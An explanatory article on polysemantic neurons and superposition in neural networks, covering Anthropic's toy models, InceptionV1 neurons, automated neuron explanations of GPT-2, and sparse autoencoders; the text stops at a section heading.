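# Polysemantic neurons and superposition: from large networks to toy models and back

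## What are polysemantic neurons, and how were they found?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated kinds of input. One much-cited example, in a network that classifies photographs, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons occur in image and text networks, and they make mechanistic interpretability harder. This field tries to work out how a network arrives at its output from its internal numbers. If every neuron stood for one thing, a researcher could list what each one detects. But when a neuron responds to five different things, its activity doesn't show which of them is present.

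The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, so the properties have to share neurons. Versions of this idea go back to at least 2016. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic built very small networks in which they could observe superposition, and others have since tried to apply the explanation to large models.

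### Layers, features and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The layer's output for a given input is a list of numbers called its activation vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each entry. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer that applies its nonlinear function to each coordinate separately.

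A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a curve" or "this text is French". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's small networks. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which is too narrow because a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on chemical structures that no one has a concept for yet. The third, which they used, defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They conceded that this is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply because it refers to a network that may not exist.

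According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in a layer's activation space. If features 1 and 2 are active with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, plus similar terms for any other active features. The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's direction measures how far the vector points that way, and so gives a reading of the feature. The hypothesis covers only how activations represent features. The features themselves can be highly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, whether a photograph contains a dog is a highly nonlinear function of its pixels.

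The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector. Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though gender were a direction. Network architecture gives another reason to expect this. A layer begins by computing weighted sums, which are dot products, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. A feature stored in a more complicated format would take several layers to extract.

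The hypothesis has survived at least one test that it could have failed. Researchers studied a small language model that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. They could recover the board position from its activations with a nonlinear probe (a small extra network that takes the activations as input), but not with linear probes. Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested that the model might use a different set of features from the one the probes assumed. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who had the same idea, then found such a set. For each square, the model represents whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and a linear probe can recover the board in those terms. His account is among the comments in the revised version of the paper by Elhage and colleagues.

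Even if features are directions, they need not align with neurons. The coordinate axes of a word embedding have no special meaning, because one could apply any invertible transformation to every word vector and undo it in the weights that follow without changing the network's output. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so an arbitrary transformation before it generally can't be undone afterward. A layer with a ReLU therefore has a privileged basis, meaning that its axes are distinct from other directions, and this can encourage features to align with them during training. A neuron is monosemantic if it aligns with one feature and is not used to represent any other.

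### Three directions in a plane

Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to represent three features, A, B and C, as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two of these arrows is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is -1/2. If only A is active, with strength 1, the reading for A is 1, but the readings for B and C are -1/2 even though neither is present. This effect of one active feature on the reading of another is called interference.

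Here a ReLU removes the interference by turning both readings of -1/2 into zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both active, A and B each read 1 - 1/2 = 1/2 and C reads -1. The ReLU then leaves the right two features, but at half their true strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and all three readings are zero.

The arrangement therefore works better the less often the features are active together. The density p of a feature is the probability that it is active on a given input, and its sparsity is S = 1 - p. If A, B and C are independent and each has a density of 0.5, two or more of them are active on half of all inputs. If each has a density of 0.01, this happens on only about three inputs in ten thousand, so the layer can represent three features in two dimensions with very little interference.

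An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a layer uses this extra room to represent more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular. A related body of mathematics, compressed sensing, shows that one can often reconstruct a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most entries in the long list are zero.

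### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

Researchers observed polysemantic neurons well before they had this explanation for them. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces the modern observations to Szegedy and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues described vision neurons that respond to unrelated things.

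Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the fullest early account of polysemantic neurons in *Zoom In*. The group, then at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. The essay's main examples come from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. To examine a neuron, they optimised an artificial image to activate it as strongly as possible, collected the ImageNet photographs that activated it most, drew test images of their own, and inspected the weights connecting it to the layers before and after.

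Unlike polysemantic neurons, many neurons turned out to respond to a single feature. One family in an early layer detects curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron in it responds to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one curve detector, its activity gradually faded and the detector for the next orientation became active. They also set a curve detector's weights by hand, based on their understanding of how it works, and the copy behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that these tests can't rule out a rare second stimulus, but passing all of them is a fair standard for calling a neuron "monosemantic" in practice.

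The neuron labelled 4e:55, in a later layer, responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. This is evidence against the neuron detecting a single shared property, such as an arrangement of two round shapes common to eyes and headlights. Such neurons make a network's weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that one cannot consider separately.

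The essay also describes a case that helps explain why such neurons exist. A layer in the middle of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The weights to the next layer spread this car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect other things, often dogs, rather than forming a better car detector. Because the network already had a neuron for cars alone, difficulty telling cars from dogs cannot explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and explained it as a way to save neurons. As long as cars and dogs do not appear in the same picture, a later layer can still tell which is present, so the car feature does not need its own neuron.

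This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one circuit in one network. The weights show that the car feature spreads across neurons. The authors inferred that this spreading saves neurons and that training favours it for this reason, and they presented their general claims about neural networks as speculative. They also did not count how many neurons are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues later remarked that the share in InceptionV1 rises with depth, which would fit the explanation if features in deeper layers are rarer, as a floppy ear is rarer in photographs than an edge.

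### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2

Clean neurons seem to be much scarcer in language models. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. In the experience of Elhage and colleagues, neurons in the first layer with a privileged basis are often extremely polysemantic. To explain this, they guessed that the layer may partly serve to distinguish uses of the same string of letters, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and that features this specific are very rarely active.

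Impressions of this kind depend on which neurons somebody happened to look at. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to cover a whole model. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the procedure. GPT-4 is first given passages of text in which the neuron was active and writes a short explanation of what activates it. It is then given the explanation and other text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each point. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

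The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported explanations with a score of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, and added that most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives a count of 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, under the looser criterion that the explanation captures more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity.

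The other 98 percent are not necessarily polysemantic. A short explanation can fail because the neuron responds to many distinct things, as OpenAI notes, but also because the neuron tracks a single thing for which people have no word, or because GPT-4 missed a pattern. Human explainers did better than GPT-4, and scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations in light of possible counterexamples, so the explainer accounts for part of the failure.

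The successes are open to doubt as well. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, has pointed out that this way of scoring favours explanations that are too broad. For example, if a unit responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "responds to the word stop" covers every case in which the unit is active, but also many in which it is inactive. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied two stricter tests to the GPT-2 explanations. They checked whether a neuron responds to all the text its explanation covers and to no other text, and they intervened on the neuron to see whether it carries the concept in the model's own processing. Even the explanations with the highest GPT-4 confidence had high error rates in the first test and showed little or no causal effect in the second.

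The GPT-2 study establishes that an automated search for short descriptions had little success for nearly all neurons in a language model of moderate size, but it does not measure how many neurons are polysemantic. Researchers continue to find exceptions. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the part of the network where Elhage and colleagues had found neurons hardest to interpret.

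### Word senses in superposition

The idea of superposition also has roots in work on word embeddings. A standard embedding gives an ambiguous word such as "tie" a single vector, even though the word can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) concluded that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had if someone had labelled every occurrence of the word with its sense.

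The reasoning starts from a simple model of text, in which the topic varies from place to place and each topic favours certain words. Under this model, one can obtain a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it, over all its occurrences, and applying a fixed linear transformation. If a word has two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times, its vector is therefore a weighted sum of the vectors for the two senses, with weights f₁/(f₁ + f₂) and f₂/(f₁ + f₂). To test this prediction, the researchers created artificial ambiguous words by merging pairs of unrelated words throughout a copy of Wikipedia. For GloVe, a common type of embedding, the vectors of the merged words had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted ones when they merged a thousand pairs (1 would be a perfect match), and 0.77 when they merged thirty thousand.

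Splitting a real word into its senses is harder, since any vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues dealt with this by treating all words together. They looked for a list of about 2,000 vectors from which they could build every word's vector, at least nearly, by adding a few entries. The list is far longer than the few hundred dimensions that such embeddings usually have. This technique, sparse coding, came from neuroscience and image processing. Because many words have to reuse the same entries, an entry tends to capture a topic such as clothing, which one sense of "tie" shares with "shoe" and "jacket". Arora and colleagues called the entries atoms of discourse. Gabriel Goh, who later co-wrote *Zoom In*, extended the approach to other kinds of embedding. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied a descendant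 of the approach, the sparse autoencoder, to the commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

Elhage and colleagues regard the paper on word senses as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. It uses the same word as *Zoom In* but explains it differently. The senses of "tie" end up in one vector because the embedding has one vector per word and averages over all its uses. This derivation doesn't depend on a shortage of dimensions. In the *Zoom In* account, cars and dogs share neurons in InceptionV1 because there are too few neurons. The list of 2,000 atoms is closer to that account, because it describes a space that holds many more topics than it has dimensions.

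### Polysemanticity without superposition, and the reverse

Polysemanticity is the observation that some neurons respond to more than one feature. Superposition is the claim that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, each along a direction. If a layer does this, at least some of its neurons must be polysemantic, but a layer can also have polysemantic neurons without representing more features than it has neurons.

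A layer with two neurons can represent two features, active with strengths a and b, by setting the first neuron's activation to (a + b)/√2 and the second's to (a - b)/√2. This is the arrangement of one neuron per feature, rotated by 45 degrees. (Adding a constant to both neurons keeps their values above zero, so that a ReLU would change nothing.) Both neurons now vary with both features, so anyone studying them one at a time would call them polysemantic. Yet dividing the sum of the two activations by √2 gives exactly a, and dividing their difference by √2 gives exactly b. The features don't interfere with each other, and there are no more features than dimensions. The same is possible with a thousand neurons and a thousand features, with every neuron responding to every feature.

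Elhage and colleagues distinguish the two cases using the matrix of dot products between all pairs of feature directions. A layer exhibits superposition exactly when this matrix is not invertible. For the rotated pair, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is invertible. For the three arrows at 120 degrees, it has ones on the diagonal and -1/2 elsewhere, so every row adds up to zero and the matrix has no inverse.

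A privileged basis should discourage rotated codes, but it might fail to for several reasons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* considers it quite likely that training often stops at good but suboptimal solutions. When features are sparse, mixing two of them does harm only on the rare inputs where both are present, so there is little pressure to separate them. Some tasks also call for mixtures. A small network can multiply two numbers x and y by subtracting the square of x - y from the square of x + y and dividing by four. Its neurons respond whenever either number is large, so they would look polysemantic to someone who expected one neuron for x and another for y, even though the problem has only two dimensions. The essay still holds that superposition probably accounts for a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real models, and acknowledges that it has not shown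 polysemanticity arising from other causes in such models.

Superposition can also occur where polysemanticity is not defined. A word embedding has no privileged basis, so it has no neurons in the sense used here, but its vectors can represent more topics than they have coordinates. The same applies to the residual stream of a transformer language model, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results.

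Counting polysemantic neurons cannot show that a network uses superposition. That would require comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions, and nobody has a complete list of the features in a large network. This is the main reason researchers turned to very small networks trained on artificial data, where they choose the features themselves. Before 2022, as far as Elhage and colleagues knew, no one had unambiguously demonstrated that features in a neural network end up in superposition. If ordinary training did produce superposition, it was also unclear how rare the features had to be, which features would get their own neuron and which would share one, and why neurons that respond to a single feature are common in the early layers of a vision model but hard to find in a language model.

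## How does the toy model produce superposition?

In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, the input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then has to reproduce the original list. If it stores more than m features, some of them must share dimensions, and its weights show how.

### The data and the network

The input list x stands for the activations of an imagined larger network that has a neuron for every feature. The compressed list h stands for a layer of the smaller network that researchers can observe. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S. Otherwise, with probability p = 1 - S, called its density, it takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The features are independent, and in most of the experiments they have the same density.

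The network works in two steps. It first computes h = Wx, where W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns. The column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ and so on, as the linear representation hypothesis would have it. The network then computes its output:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each entry of Wᵀh is the dot product of h with one feature's direction, the same kind of reading as in the example of three arrows in a plane. The bias b adds a constant to each reading. The network uses the same weights to store features and to read them back, so it is clear which direction belongs to which feature.

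Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the average over many inputs of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ - x′ᵢ)²

The researchers choose the importance Iᵢ of each feature. An error on a feature with an importance of 1 counts ten times as much as the same error on a feature with an importance of 0.1. If Wᵢ has zero length, h contains no information about feature i, and the network does best by using the bias to output the feature's mean every time.

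### What the assumptions stand for

Each part of this set-up reflects a belief that Elhage and colleagues held about large models. The features are sparse because most positions in an image contain no dog head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. There are more features than dimensions because large language models store facts about people who are only slightly famous, and presumably about more of these people than they have neurons. Importance varies because some features improve a model's predictions more than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is valuable to a classifier that has to tell many dog breeds apart. The ReLU at the output represents the nonlinearity that a real network would apply when using the stored features in a later step.

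The set-up also leaves out much about real features. Real features are not independent; fur and ears, for example, tend to appear in the same photographs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, even a network without a ReLU can store them in superposition. Real features also differ in density, as a comma is far more common than any surname. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) gave the features unequal densities and found that the more frequent ones were more likely to receive a direction. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution of values arbitrary and think an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

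The toy model's task is also simpler than a real network's in two ways. First, the toy model receives its features already separated, whereas a real network has to work them out from pixels or words. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the revised paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer (also a co-author of the original paper) describe a variant they later tried, in which the network receives a mixture of the features. Second, the toy model only has to store its features and return them, and its loss includes a term for every feature. A language model is trained only to predict text, so a feature matters only through its effect on those predictions.

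The experiments can therefore establish that training produces superposition under these conditions. Whether the conditions hold in a large model is a separate matter.

### Why a linear network keeps only m features

Without the final ReLU, the output is simply WᵀWx + b. Elhage and colleagues adapted a result by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks to show what training then minimises. Up to a constant factor, it is

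Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 - |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first part is small if each feature's direction has a length close to 1, so that the feature comes back at full strength. Elhage and colleagues call this the feature benefit. The second part is the interference, which grows whenever two directions are not at right angles. The density of the features affects only the constant factor. It makes both parts larger or smaller together, so it has no influence on which arrangement is best.

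The three arrows at 120 degrees illustrate the trade-off. Suppose all three features have an importance of 1. If the arrows have length 1, the first part is zero, but each of the six ordered pairs has a dot product of -1/2, so the interference is 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. Dropping one feature and storing the other two at right angles gives a total of only 1. Shrinking the three arrows to a squared length of 2/3 gives their lowest possible total, which is also 1.

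*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a short proof that, when features are equally important, overlapping directions can at best match the loss from storing m features at right angles. The matrix WᵀW has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, because W has only m rows. Each eigenvalue λ lowers the loss by an amount proportional to 2λ - λ², which is greatest at λ = 1. Storing m features at right angles already gives m eigenvalues of 1, so overlapping directions cannot lower the loss further.

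If the importances differ, the tie disappears and the network keeps the m most important features, as principal component analysis would. Principal component analysis compresses data by keeping the m directions along which they vary most. Here, once each feature is scaled according to its importance, those directions are the top m features.

### What the ReLU changes

With the ReLU in place, density begins to matter. Elhage and colleagues show this by sorting inputs according to how many features are active:

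L = (1 - p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 - p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ

Lₖ sums the errors on inputs with exactly k active features. If the features are sparse enough, the first two terms account for nearly all inputs. With 20 features and a density of 0.01, 82 percent of inputs have no active features, about 16.5 percent have one, and less than 2 percent have two or more.

When nothing is active, each reading equals its bias, so the network makes an error only where a bias is positive. The more interesting term is L₁. Suppose that feature i alone is active, with a value of 1. The feature benefit is then Iᵢ(1 - ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))², which is zero if the feature comes back at full strength. Every other feature j adds interference of

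Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

In the linear network, a dot product of -1/2 caused as much error as one of +1/2. In the network with a ReLU, a negative dot product causes no error as long as the bias is not positive, because the ReLU sets the false reading to zero.

A negative bias can also remove interference from small positive overlaps. Suppose that two feature directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1. Activating one feature at full strength then gives a false reading of 0.1 for the other. If the network lengthens both directions until their squared length is 10/9, their dot product rises to 1/9. Setting both biases to -1/9 then makes the false reading 1/9 - 1/9 = 0 and the true one 10/9 - 1/9 = 1. Weaker activations are reproduced slightly less accurately, with a value of 0.5 coming back as 0.44.

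Interference still raises the loss when two features are active together, just as two active arrows in the plane were reconstructed at half strength. Elhage and colleagues did not write out these higher terms. Chen, Lau and colleagues later derived a closed formula for the theoretical loss in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023).

Considering one active feature at a time suits a very small network better than a wide layer. Guo and colleagues trained toy models with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input, so an input with only one active feature practically never occurred. Each reading contains many small positive and negative contributions, which they approximate as random noise. The variance of this noise grows with the number of active features and, when the network stores many more features than it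 has dimensions, is roughly inversely proportional to m. The ReLU and a negative bias still remove much of the noise in the readings of inactive features. Across the networks of different widths that they trained, the number of stored features always exceeded m, so superposition does not depend on inputs with a single active feature.

Superposition also doesn't depend on the ReLU in particular. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner studied a nearly identical network that has no bias and raises each reading to an odd power, such as its cube. Cubing leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but turns 0.1 into 0.001, so it suppresses small interference of either sign. They compared the lowest loss the network can reach with the loss from always outputting zero. Without superposition, the reduction is of order pm. With superposition and the cube, it is of order pm³, as long as there are more than m³ features and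 the density is below roughly 1/m³. The result leaves out constant factors, and for denser features their upper and lower bounds no longer match.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest version of the problem has two features and one dimension, so each feature's direction is a single number. The first feature has importance 1, the second has importance I, which is at most 1, and both have density p. The network could store only the first feature, with W = (1, 0), or both as an antipodal pair, with W = (1, -1), so that the first feature raises h and the second lowers it.

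In the first arrangement, feature 1 comes back perfectly. The network has no information about feature 2 and outputs its mean, which is p/2. The expected squared error is therefore the variance of the feature. An active feature has a mean square of 1/3, so the variance is p/3 - (p/2)², and the cost of dropping feature 2 is

I(p/3 - p²/4)

In the second arrangement, with the biases at zero, h = x₁ - x₂. The network outputs ReLU(x₁ - x₂) for feature 1 and ReLU(x₂ - x₁) for feature 2. If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, say with values of 0.7 and 0.2, the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Both are too low by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. Both features are active with probability p², and the average square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, so the antipodal pair costs

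(1 + I)p²/6

Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, which happens with probability p. Storing the pair causes an error only when both are active, which happens with probability p². As the features become rarer, the second cost shrinks faster than the first. Setting the two expressions against each other shows that the pair is better whenever

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

For two equally important features, the threshold density is 4/7, or about 0.57. At a density of 0.1, dropping one feature gives a loss of 0.0308, while storing both as a pair gives 0.0033, about a ninth as much. At a density of 0.8, dropping one gives a loss of 0.107 and storing the pair gives 0.213, exactly twice as much. Without the ReLU, the pair's loss would be twice that of dropping one feature at every density, even with the best possible biases, because each feature would disturb the other's output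 whether or not the other was active.

A less important feature has to be rarer before it is worth storing, because errors on the pair also affect the more important first feature. If I = 0.1, the first feature counts ten times as much as the second, and the threshold falls to 0.16. For very small I, the threshold is close to 2I. If each feature occurs on one input in a million, the second is worth storing even when it is only about a two-millionth as important as the first.

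These formulas compare two fixed arrangements, but a trained network can adjust its weights further. Making the pair's directions slightly longer than 1 lowers its loss, so the point at which sharing begins to help is somewhat higher than the formula gives. In a comment printed with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases and found that the best weights were often similar, but not identical, to the simple ones. He also found a third arrangement, in which both features point the same way with a weight of about 1/√2 and the network in effect stores their average. It appears when both features are common and important. For equally important features, its loss is p/3 - p²/4, the same as the loss from dropping one of them in a network with biases.

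### Twenty features in five dimensions

Elhage and colleagues first trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions. Each feature was 30 percent less important than the one before it (Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ). They trained a linear network and several networks with the output ReLU, each on data of a different density.

*Toy Models of Superposition* uses two quantities to examine what a network has stored. The first is the length of Wᵢ, the vector for feature i, which is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not. The second measures whether the feature shares its dimension with others. It is the sum of the squared projections of all other features' vectors onto the direction of Wᵢ. This sum is 0 if the feature has a dimension to itself, 1/2 for each of three features at 120 degrees to one another, and 1 for a feature in an antipodal pair. If the sum is 1 or more,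 other features can together produce as strong a reading for feature i as the feature itself does.

The linear network stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU network did the same when features were always active. As the density fell, it began to store additional features in antipodal pairs. At first, only the less important features shared dimensions. At the lowest densities, all features were in superposition, and the network used negative biases to deal with the unavoidable positive interference.

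The two-feature formula helps explain this order. Each feature here has 0.7 times the importance of the one before it, and for I = 0.7 the threshold density is about 0.51. The sixth feature can therefore usefully share a dimension with the fifth at a density of 0.5. Its importance is only 0.17 times that of the first feature, so sharing with the first would not help until the density fell below about 0.24.

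The same pattern occurs in a smaller network, with five features in two dimensions. When the features are dense, the network stores the two most important at right angles. At 80 percent sparsity it stores four, as two antipodal pairs, and at 90 percent it stores all five, as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also tested a larger network, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and each feature 10 percent less important than the one before. They describe its results as essentially a rescaled version of those for 20 features. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, but their similar results make it unlikely that superposition occurs only for one particular choice of n and m.

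### Adding neurons

These networks show superposition but have no polysemantic neurons, because the compressed list h, like a word embedding, has no privileged basis. To give it one, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to this list as well, so that h = ReLU(Wx). This makes each entry of h a neuron, and the weights in W show which features activate it.

This version of the model has ten features and five neurons, and each feature is 25 percent less important than the one before. Such small networks often get stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each density and examined the one with the lowest loss. The selected networks contained the following mixtures of neurons.

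| Density p | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 and above | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| about 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 5 | 10 |

At intermediate densities, one layer contains both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features each have their own neuron, and the next three share two neurons through a kind of binary code. The codes at lower densities are more elaborate. At 0.12, one of the polysemantic neurons separates important features from unimportant ones. Each important feature activates two of the other three polysemantic neurons, and each unimportant one activates a single neuron. At 0.04 and below, every feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs, enough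 for all ten features.

This suggests that whether a feature gets its own neuron depends on its density and importance, which may explain why some neurons are easy to interpret and others are not. The table describes the best of 1,000 networks, so it shows which arrangement is optimal, not how often training finds it. However, Elhage and colleagues report that typical solutions were often similar.

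*Toy Models of Superposition* also points out a serious weakness in this version. The ReLU on the compressed layer does nothing useful for the task and only restricts how the network can encode its features, so training finds ways around it. If the layer has biases, training makes them all positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. Even without biases, a network with enough features can imitate a bias by averaging over many features. The experiment therefore works only at very small sizes. This is one reason the paper goes on to a third model, which needs the ReLU to compute the absolute value of each feature.

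### Replications and the authors' forecast

There is little doubt about how the toy model behaves, because several outside researchers repeated the experiments from a description in an early draft, without the original code. In the first version of the paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, McGrath, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI report reproducing the basic results. Sachan added that the outcome depends on the activation function, with some functions seeming to produce more polysemanticity than others. The revised version of the paper by Elhage and colleagues includes further replications. Spencer Becker-Kahn reproduced some of the main graphs, and Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, repeated the basic experiments and all those with a ReLU on the compressed layer, with identical findings.

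The link to large models rested on much weaker evidence. Elhage and colleagues thought the best test was whether the toy model matched what researchers had observed about polysemantic neurons, and they listed four observations. Polysemantic neurons exist in a wide range of networks, and they often occur in the same layer as neurons that respond to a single feature. In InceptionV1, they make up a larger share of the neurons in deeper layers. When a language model has polysemantic neurons, the neurons in its first layer are often extremely polysemantic.

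All four observations were known before the toy model existed, so the model did not predict any of them in advance. Polysemantic neurons could also exist, even beside clean ones, for reasons other than a shortage of neurons. The observations about InceptionV1 and language models are more specific, because they concern what Elhage and colleagues call a major prediction of the model, that polysemanticity increases as features become sparser. But they had not measured how rare the features in those layers are, and they listed estimating feature densities in real models among their open questions.

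"Toy Models of Superposition" considers it likely that superposition itself and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons would generalise to real networks. Perhaps the connection it found between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, would too. It describes other findings as "much more uncertain", above all the geometric shapes that features formed and the sudden jumps during training.

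## How are features extracted from large models?

In the toy model, researchers can read the feature directions directly from the columns of W. In a large model, nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers have to infer the directions, and how strongly each one is active, from activation vectors alone. Apart from training models without superposition, the main option Elhage and colleagues saw at the end of their 2022 paper was to find an overcomplete basis for an ordinary trained model. An overcomplete basis has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, and adding up a few of these directions is enough to rebuild any activation vector. Arora and colleagues had already done this for word vectors.

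Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, write feature extraction as a matrix factorization. The columns of a matrix X are activation vectors from one layer, and the aim is to find matrices Φ and α so that X is approximately Φα. The columns of Φ are feature directions, and α lists how active each feature is on each input. The entries of α can't be negative, and most of them must be zero.

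Elhage and colleagues expected this to be hard for large models. X could have millions of rows, one per neuron, and billions of columns, one per word or word fragment of text. The list of directions might have to be a thousand or more times longer than the number of neurons. Nobody knows how long it should be, so the researcher has to choose. In a model without superposition, one could count the features by counting neurons. When researchers try to train such a model, interference raises the loss, which pushes the model away from superposition. A method applied after training doesn't have this help and must undo whatever superposition is left.

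Finding α is difficult even when the directions are known, because it means recovering a long list of numbers from a short one. Classic methods solve a separate optimization problem for each activation vector. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tried several of these methods but decided against them, partly because they wanted one that could handle billions of vectors. They also worried that a powerful algorithm might recover information the model can't access, since the model's next step can read a feature only through a weighted sum and a simple nonlinearity. They instead used a sparse autoencoder, which is about as powerful as one layer of the model it analyses.

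### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes an activation vector h, turns it into a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list. Each position in the list is a latent. The part of the network that computes the list is the encoder:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the activity of latent i, eᵢ is a learned vector that the encoder uses to detect it, and bᵢ is a learned bias. The decoder then adds up one vector dᵢ per latent, in proportion to its activity, plus a constant vector c:

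ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The vectors dᵢ form the dictionary. If the method works, each of them is the direction of one of the model's features.

A sparse autoencoder reverses the order of the toy model's two halves. It starts from the compressed vector, separates it into features with a ReLU, and compresses the features again. Comparing the result with the original vector shows whether anything is missing. In some versions the encoder and decoder share their weights, so the encoder has the same formula as the toy model's output, ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

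Training runs the large model over a lot of text, records the activation vectors from one layer, and adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

|h - ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The large model doesn't change. The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the latents' activities. This sum favours short lists and changes smoothly, so gradient-based training can reduce it. Penalising the number of active latents would be a more direct way to get sparse lists, but that number changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger value gives sparser lists and worse reconstructions.

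Training could make all activities tiny and all dictionary vectors very long, reducing the penalty to almost nothing while leaving ĥ the same. To prevent this, researchers either fix the length of each dictionary vector at 1 or multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its vector.

A TopK autoencoder does not use the penalty. Its encoder computes all the activities, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher can choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

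### Rewriting two dimensions with three latents

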